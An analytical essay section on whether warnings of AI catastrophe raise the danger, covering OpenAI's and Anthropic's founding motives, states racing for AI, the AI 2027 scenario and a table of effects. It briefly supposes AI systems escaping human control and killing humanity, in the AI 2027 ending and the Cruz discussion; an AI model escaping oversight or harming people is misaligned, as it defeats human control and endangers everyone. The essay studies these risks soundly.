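Some people who hear that AI could destroy humanity decide to build it themselves. OpenAI's founding is the clearest case. Early in 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, in an email later made public through a lawsuit between them, he told Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others announced OpenAI in December.

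In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict an AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the company DeepMind get funding and been "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI.

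Altman's remark is fairly strong evidence about the decision to start OpenAI, because he knew his own reasons. He may also have enjoyed teasing a critic, and some of Yudkowsky's influence came not from warnings but from his institute's conferences, where people who wanted to build advanced AI met people with money. Still, the 2015 email shows that concern about the danger was part of OpenAI's origin.

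Anthropic followed the same pattern. Amodei writes that he founded it on the theory that a careful company could make AI safer across the industry by setting an example others would copy. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are badly inadequate.

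Whether these companies raised the danger depends on what would have happened without them. Google had money and talented researchers, so someone would probably have built powerful AI eventually. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 intensified the competition, and less competition might have left more time for safety research. The world might also be in more danger if only people unconcerned about the risk built AI. There is good evidence that warnings inspired the founders, but the claim that the founders made the world less safe is a reasonable judgement that nobody can check.

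#### Rival states

A government could also take a warning about AI as a reason to get it first, since a technology that could kill everyone could presumably defeat an enemy. Cruz said that the risk frightened him and that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, a remark that Nellis attacks in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026).

The two views are consistent if Cruz thinks the winner of the race will control the superintelligence, but they conflict if the danger is that nobody will, because an American superintelligence that escapes control would kill Americans too. A warning that explains how people could lose control therefore gives governments less reason to race than one that only stresses how powerful AI will be. A p(doom) figure given without an explanation doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of warning.

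Trump's comment about losing the race and Cruz's about robots show that fear of AI doesn't automatically make politicians want to slow down. The comments don't show that the warnings made either of them keener to race, since American politicians worried about Chinese technology long before September 2026. Similarly, Coxon told Axios that inside the companies there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

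### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the most influential detailed forecast of AI catastrophe. In the story, a leading American company automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings, the race continues and AI kills humanity, and in the other, the Americans slow down and keep control of their systems.

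The scenario's stated aims were to be accurate and to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future, without recommending either ending. ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) read it that way, as a plausible warning rather than an inevitable future.

Other readers feared that AI 2027 would help bring about the race it described. Soon after its publication, the researcher Saffron Huang objected that AI 2027 made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and obscured the points where people could intervene, which she argued made those outcomes more likely. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When an interviewer asked him about a pause, he worried that China would not pause too. His answer shows that an influential reader could take the danger seriously and still hesitate to slow down, but he may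 have held that view before reading the scenario.

Since then the group has argued more openly for delay. In July 2026 it proposed postponing superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In December, Lifland called for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. So even people who regard a race as potentially fatal keep one as a last resort, and a government could race without first trying to negotiate.

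In November the group reported that events were moving faster than in its scenario. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario.

This success doesn't show that *AI 2027* was self-fulfilling. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to automate their research with or without the scenario. Evidence of an effect would have to come from decisions that the scenario changed, such as a company speeding up its plans because its managers read it and concluded that a rival was about to win.

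### Which routes raise the danger

An announced p(doom) can affect the likelihood of catastrophe in several ways at once. The table groups these effects by whether they raise or lower it.

| What the warning leads to | Effect on the danger | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians propose rules for AI | Lower, if they pass rules that work | Strong that warnings prompted calls for rules; none yet that the danger fell |
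| Companies delay training or add checks | Lower, perhaps only slightly | Weak that public warnings caused the delay; a model's estimate of how much time it gains |
| Listeners give up | Higher | Plausible argument, but no direct measurement for p(doom) |
| Worried people found AI companies | Probably higher, because development speeds up | Strong for the founders' motives; weak for the overall effect |
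| Investors put more money into AI | Probably higher | Critics' suspicion only |
| States race to be first | Higher | Weak, because the rivalry is older than the warnings |

These effects could largely cancel out. If the forecasts led to new rules that cut the risk by five percentage points and extra competition that raised it by five, they would seem to have done nothing. Nobody has reliably estimated the size of any of these effects.

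A public warning about AI was probably more likely to start a race in 2015 than in 2026. In 2015, few organisations were trying to build human-level AI, so a warning that inspired one more founder could make a large difference. By 2026, the companies already had founders, customers and enormous investments. A warning was probably also more likely to slow the race by then, because lawmakers were paying attention and had particular companies to regulate.
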